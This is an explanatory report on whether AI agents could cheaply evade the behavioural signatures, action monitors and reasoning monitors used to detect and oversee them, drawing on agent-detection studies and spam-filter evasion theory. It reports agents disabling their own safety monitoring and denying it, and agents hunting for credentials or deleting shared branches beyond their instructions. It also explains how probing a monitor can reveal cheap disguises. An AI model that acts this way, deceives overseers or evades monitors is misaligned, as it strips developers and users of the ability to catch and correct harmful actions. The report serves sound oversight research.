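# Cheap evasion of the behavioural signatures used to monitor AI agents

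## What a behavioural signature is, and why it might be cheap to evade

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Websites, companies and AI developers want to know when an agent is at work and whether it is doing what it should. They find out partly by watching how it types, how long it pauses, in what order it does things, and what it writes while it works through a task. Regularities in this behaviour can distinguish agents from people, and often from one another. An agent might alter these regularities if it had information about them, just as spammers, malware authors and people who impersonate others to biometric systems have altered the ones that gave them away.

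### An agent fills in a form

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) set up a dummy flight-booking website and recorded seven agents and 56 students as they filled in its form. The person or organisation that runs an agent is its operator. The agent's model runs inside a harness, the software that turns the model's decisions into clicks, keystrokes and tool calls. The harness gives the model a description of the page, taken from its code, a screenshot or both. The model responds with a tool call, such as an instruction to enter "Lisbon" as the destination. The harness carries out the call, usually through a browser-automation program, and passes the changed page back to the model. This loop repeats until the form is complete.

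Meanwhile, a script on the website records what happens in the browser. A cue is any measurable feature of that record, such as the pause between two actions. A behavioural signature is a set of cues that together indicate a kind of agent or conduct. A detector is a rule or trained classifier that sorts behaviour into classes by its cues. Wang and colleagues trained one that could draw on 50 behavioural features per session. A monitor is the wider system that uses one or more detectors to watch an agent, and it can raise an alarm or block an action. Evasion means changing behaviour so that a detector misclassifies it while the agent still completes its task.

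The agent could also declare what it is. Some agents name themselves in the text that a browser sends with each request, and a newer scheme, Web Bot Auth, lets them sign requests cryptographically, which makes the claim hard to forge. But declaring is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues point out that malicious operators can leave the claim out and benign ones may use such schemes inconsistently. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* that platforms fall back on behaviour when agents do not declare themselves.

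*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) distinguishes identity from behaviour more exactly, for software on company laptops. Identity covers any string that names a piece of software or a service, such as a publisher, a package or the host at the other end of a connection, and behaviour covers everything else a defender can observe, including the timing and number of connections. An agent doesn't have to declare its identity in this sense, because a company can often see that a program is connecting to a model provider either way.

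A signature also differs from the harm that a defender fears. If an agent copies customer records to an outside server, the data has left the network even if the agent's conduct looked ordinary. ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do, run by the American non-profit MITRE, lists data theft and concealment as separate goals. Checking for the harm itself is more direct than looking for a signature, but it may come too late. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, explains that developers use monitors to stop an agent before it can cause harm. They therefore rely on conduct that precedes the harm.

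### Who watches, and who might hide

A website has to tell what kind of visitor it has from network traffic and page events alone. Its operator may want to detect an agent that has done nothing wrong, in order to bill it, slow it down or count it. Researchers have built classifiers that separate agents from people and older crawlers (*Whose Agent Are You?*, 2026) or identify the model behind a session (*Known By Their Actions*, 2026).

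A developer monitoring its own agents for misconduct usually knows which model is running. It wants to learn whether the agent is making a mistake, attempting something unauthorised or pursuing a strategy nobody approved. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) sets these as the targets for monitoring. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places the developer can look: the model's internal activations, its written reasoning (the text it produces while working on a task), its external actions and its messages to other agents. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the monitor is now commonly another language model that reviews the actions, the written reasoning or both. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that such monitors have become the main form of agent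 oversight inside AI developers.

Evidence from one of these settings does not always apply to another. A website's ability to recognise an agent by its typing gives a developer little evidence about whether a language model would notice sabotage in a thousand lines of code. Companies looking for unapproved agents on their staff's laptops fall between the two settings, because they have a developer's access to the machine but, like a website, are trying to detect whether an agent is present.

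Who is hiding the agent also matters. The model chooses what to do next and how to word it, the maker of the harness determines how those choices become keystrokes and network requests, and the operator picks the model, the harness and the instructions. On a website, all three may contribute to evasion, since an operator who wants an agent to pass for a person can choose a harness built for that. A developer monitoring its own agent is normally the operator and often the maker of the harness too, so any evasion is left to the model, which can use only the means the harness allows. Many agents have nobody trying to hide them. Canale and Soulis describe four kinds of actor, only one of which deliberately conceals an agent, and they consider the well-meaning employee who never asked permission the most important by volume. A detector can therefore be useful against most agents but fail against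 the few that somebody has disguised.

Disguise is also different from sabotage of the monitor. ATT&CK grouped the two under "Defense Evasion" until April 2026, when MITRE split that heading into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026). MITRE's *Stealth* entry describes an intruder who tries to "remain indistinguishable from benign activity while leaving defensive systems intact", while MITRE defines Defense Impairment as direct interference with those systems. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring during their tasks, and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). That is a serious failure, but it isn't evidence that an agent can change its behavioural signature. Access controls and tamper alarms protect a monitor from being switched off, but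 they do nothing against an agent that leaves the monitor running and looks harmless to it.

### How to tell whether a detector works

Recall is the share of target cases that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both are needed because a detector can reach perfect recall by flagging everything. One of Choudhary and colleagues' single-cue detectors labelled every session an agent, so it caught every agent, but only a third of its flags were correct.

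The F1 score combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall. If P is precision and R is recall, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both P and R are high. The invented counts below are for one detector applied to two populations of 10,000 sessions.

| | Website where half the visitors are agents | Company where one session in 100 is misconduct |
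|---|---|---|
| Cases sought | 5,000 | 100 |
| Cases caught | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless cases | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99% | 48% |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, yet more than half its alarms at the company are false because misconduct is rare there. An F1 score therefore depends on the mix of cases in the test data. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.9994 for their behavioural classifier, but their data had about 7,000 agent sessions and 546 human ones, which is very different from the mix on most websites.

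Rarity is an especially serious problem for developers. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. At the table's false-alarm rate of 1%, ten million harmless runs would have produced 100,000 false alarms. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but its recall is hard to judge because nobody can count the cases that both it and the employees missed.

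Many detectors give each case a suspicion score, and their owner sets the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank guilty cases above innocent ones, whatever the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two guilty cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three innocent ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the detector ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. A detector with a good AUROC can still have poor recall at the very low false-alarm rates that a busy developer can tolerate.

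All of these figures depend on the cases in the test. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers generated them. For evasion, the useful comparison is between recall before and after the behaviour changes, at the same false-alarm rate.

### The argument in four premises

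Evasion is cheap if it costs the evader little in money, time or quality of work. The argument that agents could evade their monitors cheaply, and keep doing so, rests on four premises:

1. Monitors rely on cues that are incidental to the conduct they seek.
2. The agent can know those cues.
3. The agent can change them without giving up its task.
4. The defender cannot restore detection at similar cost.

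All four conditions have to hold for the same evader in the same setting. For example, a harness maker's ability to change a cue does not help a model that cannot control its harness.

A cue is incidental when the conduct could go on without it. Pauses between keystrokes don't affect whether a flight gets booked. Choudhary and colleagues traced the signature in their data to browser-automation software and found no evidence of the model's reasoning in it. Canale and Soulis make the general point algebraically, describing a running program *p* by the pair *x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))*, where β is its behaviour and ι its identity. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if β(a) = β(b) while ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Any detector *f* that depends only on β must then give f(a) = f(b). If *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script that runs the same commands while connected to a different service, the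 detector either misses the agent or flags the script.

In Canale and Soulis's trial, two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin, while a detector that also checked the identity of the remote service flagged none. The rules were crude, and they do not rule out that finer features, such as timing, could separate real agents from real scripts.

A detector would refute premise 1 if an agent could not remove the cues it relies on without giving up the conduct itself. Such detectors exist for blatant misconduct. Taylor, summarising an AISI report on oversight, writes that watching actions alone gives a baseline of oversight where harmful actions are plainly incriminating. For example, an agent that has to delete an audit log to reach its goal cannot avoid issuing the deletion. The premise looks stronger for websites, which often want to detect only whether a visitor is an agent, than for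 developers, who watch for specific harms.

Whether the agent can know the cues depends heavily on who is evading. Operators and harness makers can read the research, and Wang and colleagues published all their materials. A model might have seen the same papers in training, or might infer from experience what draws a response. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares this with malware analysis and invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. There is evidence for a weaker kind of knowledge called evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. AISI finds that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. But a model can suspect that it is being watched without knowing what the monitor measures. Premise 2 would fail for models if they could name a monitor's cues no better than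 by guessing, even with access to the public literature, or if defenders could keep the cues secret with little effort.

Published opinion and published results disagree about how easily the cues can be changed. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) dismisses some passively collected cues as unreliable because they are easy to alter. Yet the three-class detectors of Choudhary and colleagues missed no agent at any of five levels of disguise, though the trial covered only one automation framework and one model. An incidental cue can evidently still be hard to change, particularly when the evader does not control the software that produces it. Premise 3 would be false if disguised agents failed more of their tasks or became much slower, or if the cue did not change at all. A fair test has to measure detection and task success on the same runs, because a disguise that evades the detector is useless if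 it makes the agent fail its task.

The defender's obvious response is to retrain the detector on examples of the changed behaviour. This may take little effort when the signature has redundant cues. After Choudhary and colleagues removed one of their most informative cues, other cues carried the same information and agent recall stayed at 100%. But a defender who has stopped catching disguised agents may have few examples to retrain on. Flagging a broader range of behaviour causes more false alarms, and Canale and Soulis expect a detector that interrupts every software build to lose its users' trust within a day.

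*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, gives a worse outlook for developers. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts, it concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. This is a forecast, and the paper does not compare the resources each side would need. Premise 4 would be false if defenders could regain their earlier recall, at their earlier false-alarm rate, with about the same resources as the evader had used, and could do so each time the behaviour changed.

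## The behaviours that give AI agents away, and what produces them

The first premise was that monitors rely on cues incidental to the conduct they are meant to detect. Testing it requires knowing where each cue comes from. A model's decision to enter a destination passes through the harness, the browser-automation program, the browser and an encrypted connection before the website records it. Each of these can leave its own cues. For example, the opening messages of the connection vary with the browser's version and the computer's processor.

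| What produces the cue | Examples | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choices | Which pages the agent visits, whether it rewrites an entry | The model, within its instructions |
| The harness | Typing or pasting, programmed pauses | The harness maker |
| Browser-automation software and the browser | A pointer that jumps, the sequence of page events | The developers of that software, and the harness maker who chose it |
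| The network connection and the host computer | Encryption settings, request headers, the timing and size of packets | Mostly whoever runs the computer |

The model controls only the first row. It can visit pages in a different order, but it cannot directly change the events that the software beneath it generates. If the harness offers only one tool for entering text, "Lisbon" reaches the page in the same way no matter why the model enters it. Harness makers and operators have more control, but the browser and the computer still determine much of what happens.

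### Seven agents on a test website

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks, the first of which was the flight-booking form. In the second, visitors searched a shop, filtered the results and put an item in a basket. In the third, they read a forum thread and wrote a long reply. Each of the seven agents made 1,000 attempts across the three tasks, and the 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. Besides the 50 behavioural features of each session, the researchers extracted 418 browser features, which describe the browser and the computer it runs on, such as screen size, fonts and time zone.

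The browser features alone gave an F1 score of 0.82. Three of the agents (Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and OpenAI's Atlas) ran on the researchers' own computers and produced identical browser features on the same Mac. Behavioural features separated them almost perfectly, and a classifier that used both sets made no mistakes on the test data.

Typing was among the most informative behaviours. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Perplexity's Comet pasted their text. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed keys, while Claude normally filled in the whole field at once with no keystrokes. Browser Use and Skyvern are open source, so the researchers could compare their code with what the website had recorded. Skyvern sets a pause of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, and the recorded average was 9.5. Browser Use sets 18 milliseconds, but the recorded average was about 5, a rhythm that neither the model nor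 the programmer had chosen. The browser probably queued events and processed them in bursts.

The forum task included an instruction to enter text with keystrokes instead of pasting it. Only Claude changed its method in response, and its keystrokes came less than a millisecond apart, far faster than any person types. The study does not establish why some agents kept pasting. Their models may have ignored the instruction, or their harnesses may have supported only pasting.

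Every agent's pointer jumped straight from one click target to the next, whereas the students' pointers left a continuous trail. Features of that trail were among the strongest for separating people from agents. Scrolling also helped distinguish the agents from one another. Skyvern jumped straight to its target element, which is the default behaviour of Playwright, the automation program it uses. Others, including Claude and Comet, moved down the page in short bursts. Wang and colleagues think this is because agents that work from screenshots have to view a page piece by piece, while agents that receive the page's code already have the location of everything on it. If so, screenshot-based agents need the bursts to see the page, even though the shopping task itself doesn't require them.

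Only a few of the cues in the study look like decisions by a model. Skyvern, for example, repeatedly typed an entry, deleted it and typed something equivalent. The researchers suggest that the model may have generated several versions of the entry and the agent tried them in turn.

The behavioural classifier had also learned a good deal about the tasks themselves. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score fell to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on the shop and 0.63 on the flight form. The flight form score was 0.369 lower than when the classifier had trained on all three tasks. A website could not assume that a detector trained on its checkout page would work on its message board. However, mistaking one agent for another also lowers this F1 score, so the fall does not mean that the classifier mistook a third of the agents for people.

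The combined classifier held up much better on unseen tasks, with a fall of at most 0.068, but its browser features came from the same few computers in training and testing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these features largely reflect the test environments. On a live website, the same agents would run on thousands of unfamiliar computers, where browser features would probably help less. Some human visitors would also have browser features that match an agent's. The study's data included no such people, and the researchers warn against expecting the same in practice.

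Detecting agents from their behaviour also takes time. The behavioural classifier kept improving for about the first three minutes of a session, and most agents had finished their task by then. With the browser features added, its performance levelled off after about one minute.

Wang and colleagues compared their classifier with a defence that many websites already use, the free bot-management tool from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. They turned on both of the tool's controls for AI visitors and tested the seven agents. Their classifier detected all seven, while Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. The other six completed their tasks, even though Cloudflare stopped some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the block probably depended on Manus identifying itself.

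This comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of these agents on the same website and had to choose only among the seven agents and a person. Cloudflare's tool had no such training, and it was the free version. The result is good evidence that a tool relying on declared identity misses most current agents, but weaker evidence of how well behavioural detection would work on a busy website with many agents it had not been trained on.

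The study also found that current agents do not actively evade detection "out of the box", so its high scores were measured on agents that nobody had tried to disguise. Some were easy to tell apart because their makers had no reason to make them harder to distinguish. Even ordinary updates can change a signature, as happened when ChatGPT Agent's browser features shifted during the study.

### The same model in different harnesses

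Running different agent software on the same model helps show how much of a signature comes from the model. *Whose Agent Are You?*, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, did this with three of its six agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, which all ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The other three were computer-use agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each running its own company's model. Every agent went through seven test pages 30 times. The pages set small puzzles, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and a quiz whose answer buttons had misleading labels in the page's code. Thirty people and three conventional web crawlers provided a comparison.

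The Amherst team collected four kinds of feature: the timing of requests, the settings a browser offers when it opens an encrypted connection, the headers (lines of text sent with each request) and behaviour on the page. It trained a classifier on 29 runs of each type of visitor, tested it on the remaining run, and repeated this until every run had been used as the test. Request timing alone identified 86% of visitors, encryption settings alone 77% and headers alone 82%. Behaviour on the page identified every agent and every person correctly, both alone and combined with the other features. The team left crawlers out of those two tests because they do not run the script that records behaviour.

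The classifier easily distinguished the three agents that shared GPT-5.4-mini, so their differences must have come from their harnesses, including how each one presents a page to the model.

A comparison of the two studies also suggests that the harness affects how agents enter text. Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields without keystrokes on Wang and colleagues' website, but *Whose Agent Are You?* recorded roughly 40 to 70 key presses per session from Anthropic's computer-use agent. ChatGPT's agent pasted its text in the first study and typed it in the second. The model versions may have differed as well, but the harness is the likelier cause because whether an agent pastes or types depends so directly on its tools. A detector trained on Claude in one product may therefore be of little use for detecting Claude in another.

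Some network cues have causes even further from the model. Chrome and related browsers change the order in which they offer encryption methods depending on whether the processor has built-in support for one of them. The six agents fell into two groups by this order, probably because they ran on different computers. Another setting was unique to Browser Use, which suggests that it runs a slightly different build of Chrome. The agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were almost identical at this level, and a classifier given only encryption settings or only headers never identified Google's. Classifiers using request timing told the three apart fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and those using behaviour on the page did so without error.

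Some of the paper's explanations are guesses. All six agents sent their headers in a changing order, and the team suggests that the agents' reasoning may rearrange headers to suit the task, or that some automation software assembles them dynamically. The second explanation is more plausible, because a model that issues a click command does not normally handle the headers of the resulting request.

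The last puzzle showed a confirmation a few seconds after a click. The agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google skipped it in all 30 runs, and so did Skyvern. According to the team, these agents list the pages before they start, and the last item is the easiest to lose. The harness evidently shapes even some of the choices that appear to be the model's own, because Skyvern ran on the same model as AutoGen and Browser Use, which work step by step and did not show the same pattern. But the harness doesn't determine all of those choices, since *Known By Their Actions* was able to identify the model behind a session from what the agent did.

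The skipped puzzle may also help explain the perfect score, because the behavioural features included which test pages a visitor had been to and whether it had completed them. An agent that always misses the same page is easy to recognise on this website, but the cue may be useless on another. The team did check whether the classifier was recognising the laboratory's computers and connections instead of the agents. When it removed the features most likely to identify those computers and connections, the F1 score fell from 0.74 to 0.71 for encryption settings and from 0.79 to 0.74 for headers, while the behavioural features still identified every agent. The team did not test new versions of the agents or any browser outside the Chrome family, and it left testing against deliberate disguise to future work.

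A website that wants to keep an agent away from its content has to decide early, when it has observed little behaviour. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the types of visitor, had passed 60%. At that stage the classifier relied mostly on headers and encryption settings, which the model does not produce. Behaviour contributed more as the session went on.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

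An observer who cannot see the page may still recognise an agent from its network traffic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded the encrypted traffic between users and specialised agents, such as ones that search scientific literature or draw diagrams. Encryption hides the content but leaves the size and timing of packets visible. The researchers measured the number of packets and the volume of data in short slices of each recording, then trained a neural network on these measurements. It identified which of 50 agents was in use with an F1 score of 0.866, and which of five kinds of activity was under way with a score of 0.924. The median score for identifying agents stayed above 0.80 when the test included agents that were not in the training data.

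Some patterns in an agent's traffic come from the task it is doing. When an agent generated an image, the traffic showed a short text description, then a wait, then a large burst of data. A web search produced one burst while the agent retrieved pages and another while it summarised them. These patterns are more closely tied to the task than the gap between two keystrokes is, because an agent cannot deliver an image without sending it.

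These behaviours appear only when the agent does what it specialises in. An email-writing agent that answers a casual question about health produces much the same traffic as any chatbot. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed their prompts to trigger each agent's main functions, which probably made the agents easier to identify than they would be in everyday use.

The eavesdropper in this study sits between the user and the agent's provider, on a link that the websites the agent visits do not have access to. The researchers present their results as a privacy threat, since someone who often consults a diagnostic agent may be a doctor or ill. The method used the agent preferences of 49 real users to guess each user's occupation from 12 broad categories, and its top three guesses included the correct one 69% of the time.

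The first premise largely holds for websites, because an agent can make a booking without the pointer jumps or the regular keystrokes. But most of these cues come from the harness, the browser or the computer, and the model could not remove them just by choosing to.

### What a developer's monitor looks for

A developer monitoring its own agents has little use for typing rhythm, because it usually has a complete record of their tool calls, including the commands they ran and the files and credentials they used. It may also have their written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring, in order: probes of the model's internal activations, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and a human response.

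Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in unusual detail a monitor that relies on an agent's actions. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions before they take effect, so a person doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since 14 August 2026.

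The monitor applies more than twenty rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data to outsiders, disabling logs and searching through stored credentials for one that works. Anthropic instructs the monitor to judge a command by what it would do, whatever its wording. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Removing the prose and the results of tool calls also improved the monitor's performance on a test set of unauthorised actions.

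Most of these cues are part of the misconduct, because an agent cannot leak data or disable a log without running a command that does so. The agent can vary the command, but a monitor that correctly identifies what commands do can still detect any version that causes the harm.

Searching for credentials is a less clear case, because which cues count as incidental depends on what the developer has decided to forbid. Anthropic describes an agent that hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The company treats the search itself as misconduct, since the tokens might be meant for a different task. A developer worried only about what an agent might do with a stolen token would have to treat the search as incidental, because an agent that already held the token could do the same damage without searching.

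The same action can also be misconduct in one session and ordinary work in another, so a monitor that correctly detects the action can still be wrong about whether anyone authorised it. For example, deleting old branches of a code repository is fine if the user asked for it. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting the shared remote copies, which the user may not have meant.

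Anthropic's error rates suggest that this is the harder problem. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, many of which involved some form of concealment, and 17% (nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The last figure is imprecise because there were so few real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the dangerous action but mistook something the user had said for permission. The agents in these cases were trying to help and were not hiding anything. A monitor can evidently miss dangerous actions even when no one is trying to evade it, so a miss is not necessarily evidence of disguise.

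A cue can be hard to recognise even when it is part of the misconduct. An agent that sabotages a program has to edit the code, but honest agents edit code all the time. Anthropic's monitor does not check edits inside the user's project, because people can review them later through version control. Those reviewers still have to understand what an edit does to recognise it as harmful.

An agent's written reasoning may reveal a purpose that its actions leave unclear. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research organisations, recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misconduct and may not last. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors with access to written reasoning outperform those with access only to actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier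 to monitor.

This result is compatible with Anthropic's finding that its monitor did better without the agent's prose, because the two concern different kinds of failure. An agent that oversteps because it is eager to help has no bad intention to reveal, and its text is more likely to contain a sincere and persuasive argument that the action is fine. If an agent is pursuing a goal that it knows its developer would reject, that goal may appear only in its reasoning. Anthropic therefore regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. Monitoring actions can stop a harmful command from an agent that conceals its reasoning, and monitoring reasoning can expose a plan whose individual steps look harmless.

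Written reasoning is partly incidental to misconduct. An agent can delete a file without first writing that it intends to cause damage, so a monitor could lose that statement of intent as a cue while the harm stayed the same. But if a model cannot manage a complicated piece of sabotage without reasoning through it in text, some of that text is necessary. How much is necessary depends on what the model can do without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines this ability, along with how far a model can control its written reasoning. The researchers found that stronger base models and some changes of architecture improve reasoning without written steps. They regard this as an imperfect proxy, but together with their measure of control, it leads them to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor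 through their written reasoning.

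## How the cost of evasion is defined, and what spam showed about it

The cost of evasion includes the fixed cost of finding a disguise that works, which may involve studying the detector, writing software and making failed attempts. The evader does this work once and can then reuse the disguise. Each reuse has a marginal cost, such as extra time or computing. The disguise may also make the conduct less effective, for example if a spammer removes the sentence most likely to sell the product.

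Let F be the fixed cost, m the marginal cost and ℓ the value lost through reduced effectiveness. An evader who uses a disguise n times pays, on average:

cost per use = F/n + m + ℓ

Evasion is cheap for the evader if this sum is small compared with what an undetected use is worth. A disguise that took months to find can still be cheap if it works a million times. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives an example using the test messages a spammer might send to study a filter. If the resulting disguise gets 10 million emails through, 100,000 test messages are reasonable, since that is one test for every hundred emails. But even 10,000 tests might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, since that is ten per account.

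The defender's costs also need to be separated. Building a detector is mostly a fixed cost, while retraining is a recurring one, needed whenever the behaviour changes. Retraining requires examples that somebody has labelled as harmful or harmless. These labels are fairly easy to get for email, because many users will mark their own spam, but a developer looking for rare sabotage has no similar group of people to provide them. False alarms are a daily cost, even when nobody is attempting evasion.

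These two sets of costs interact. If the defender retrains quickly, the disguise stops working sooner, so the evader gets fewer uses out of it (n falls) and each use costs more. The fourth premise, that the defender cannot restore detection at similar cost, therefore depends on how quickly the defender can retrain as well as on how much retraining costs.

### The least costly message that a filter accepts

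Researchers formally defined these costs while studying spam filters. Many filters of the early 2000s were statistical. They weighted each word by how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail, added up the weights of the words in a message, and flagged the message if the total passed a threshold. Such a filter is linear because each word adds its weight to the score regardless of the other words. The most popular type, naive Bayes, sets the weights using probabilities and treats the words as independent of one another.

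Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, define the cost of evading such a filter. Let x be a message, described by its features, and let c(x) be 1 if the filter flags it and 0 if the filter accepts it. Let a(x) be the cost to the spammer of sending x instead of the message that would sell best. The minimal adversarial cost is then:

MAC(c, a) = min { a(x) : c(x) = 0 }

In words, it is the cost of the least costly message that the filter accepts. Lowd and Meek concentrate on costs that add up feature by feature. If x\* is the spammer's ideal message and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, then:

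a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − x\*ᵢ|

Some changes cost more than others. Lowd and Meek expect that removing the product's name would reduce an advertisement's effectiveness more than removing most other words. The minimal cost is the marginal cost plus the loss of effectiveness, m + ℓ, and excludes the fixed cost of finding the message.

Suppose a filter flags every message that scores above 5, and a spammer's ideal advertisement scores 8. The spammer can make three kinds of change.

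| Change to the advertisement | Effect on the score | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the product's name | −4 | 6 |
| Remove the discount offer | −3 | 2 |
| Add an unrelated sentence | −1 each | 1 each |

The score has to fall by 3. Removing the discount achieves this at a cost of 2, adding three unrelated sentences would cost 3, and removing the name would cost 6, so the minimal cost is 2.

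Now suppose the defender retrains the filter. The advertisement still scores 8, but the product's name accounts for 7 points and the discount for 1, and adding unrelated sentences no longer lowers the score. The spammer has to remove the name, which raises the minimal cost to 6. If a delivered advertisement is worth only 5, disguising it is no longer worthwhile. The cost rises because the filter now relies on something the spammer needs, instead of relying partly on incidental cues. The new filter may also raise more false alarms, since a pharmacy's genuine emails to its customers name the same product.

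### A game in which both sides pay

A year earlier, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had modelled spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter's owner. The owner gains from each correct decision, loses from each mistake and may incur a cost for measuring a feature. The spammer gains ΔU when a message that the filter would have flagged gets through, and incurs a cost W(x, x′) for changing message x into x′. The spammer does best by finding the lowest-cost version that the filter accepts and sending it only if W(x, x′) < ΔU. For instance, a spammer will not change an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

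The filter's owner can anticipate this. Dalvi and colleagues built an adversary-aware filter, which estimates how likely a message is to be a disguised version of some other spam. They tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words in one version of the test, and replace up to 20 words with synonyms in another. The results below are for an owner who considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed spam.

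| Filter and type of spam | Spam missed, out of 481 | Legitimate mail flagged, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, undisguised spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam reduced the ordinary filter's recall from 80% to zero, and the adversary-aware filter restored it to 81% with no false alarms. When the spam used synonyms instead, recall recovered only to 66%. The added computing was trivial, since both versions of the filter took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

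The recovery depends on assumptions that Lowd and Meek call unrealistic: each side knows all the other's costs, the spammer knows the filter's exact weights, and the spammer assumes that the filter's owner is not expecting a disguise. The experiment shows that a defender who can predict a disguise exactly can undo most of its effect, but recovering from an unexpected disguise is harder.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns repeatedly, and in the version with added words their strategies never settled. When spammers overused a set of innocent words, those words began to indicate spam, so spammers dropped them. The words then became innocent again, and spammers went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, but the adversary-aware filter did better than an ordinary one in every round. In this model neither side gains a permanent advantage, and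 the defender has to keep putting in effort to keep up.

### What an evader can learn by testing

*Adversarial Learning* drops the assumption that the spammer knows the filter, and instead lets the spammer submit any message and see whether the filter accepts it. Each test is a query, and the number of queries needed to find a cheap disguise measures the fixed cost. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable if this number grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the description lengths of the filter and the starting messages. If it grew exponentially, the search would soon become impractical.

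They prove two main results for linear filters, which flag a message when w · x > T, where w is the list of weights and T the threshold:

- If the features can take any numerical value and costs add up as above, an evader can find a disguise that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε greater than zero.
- If each feature is simply present or absent and every change costs the same, an evader can find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum.

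In both cases a polynomial number of queries is enough. But the evader must start with one message that the filter flags and one that it accepts, know which features the filter might use, and be able to set them at will. The filter must also classify messages consistently and stay the same throughout. Lowd and Meek leave open how well an evader would do against a filter that its owner often retrains.

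Another of their theorems bears on the second premise, that the agent can know the cues. When each feature is either present or absent, determining whether a given feature can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so it is believed to have no fast general solution. The evader can still find a disguise within twice the minimal cost. An evader who can run enough tests therefore doesn't need to know exactly which cues matter, and a defender who keeps the cues secret but visibly rejects every failed attempt may be giving the evader the information it needs.

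The theorems do not extend to every detector. Lowd and Meek describe a filter, impractical for email, that accepts only two messages. An evader who starts with one of them could find the other, possibly lower-cost, message only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

To see what the theorems meant in practice, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. They set both to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to inconsistent labels. The typical disguise changed 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and which words the evader could use. More than half the disguises had a cost within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%.

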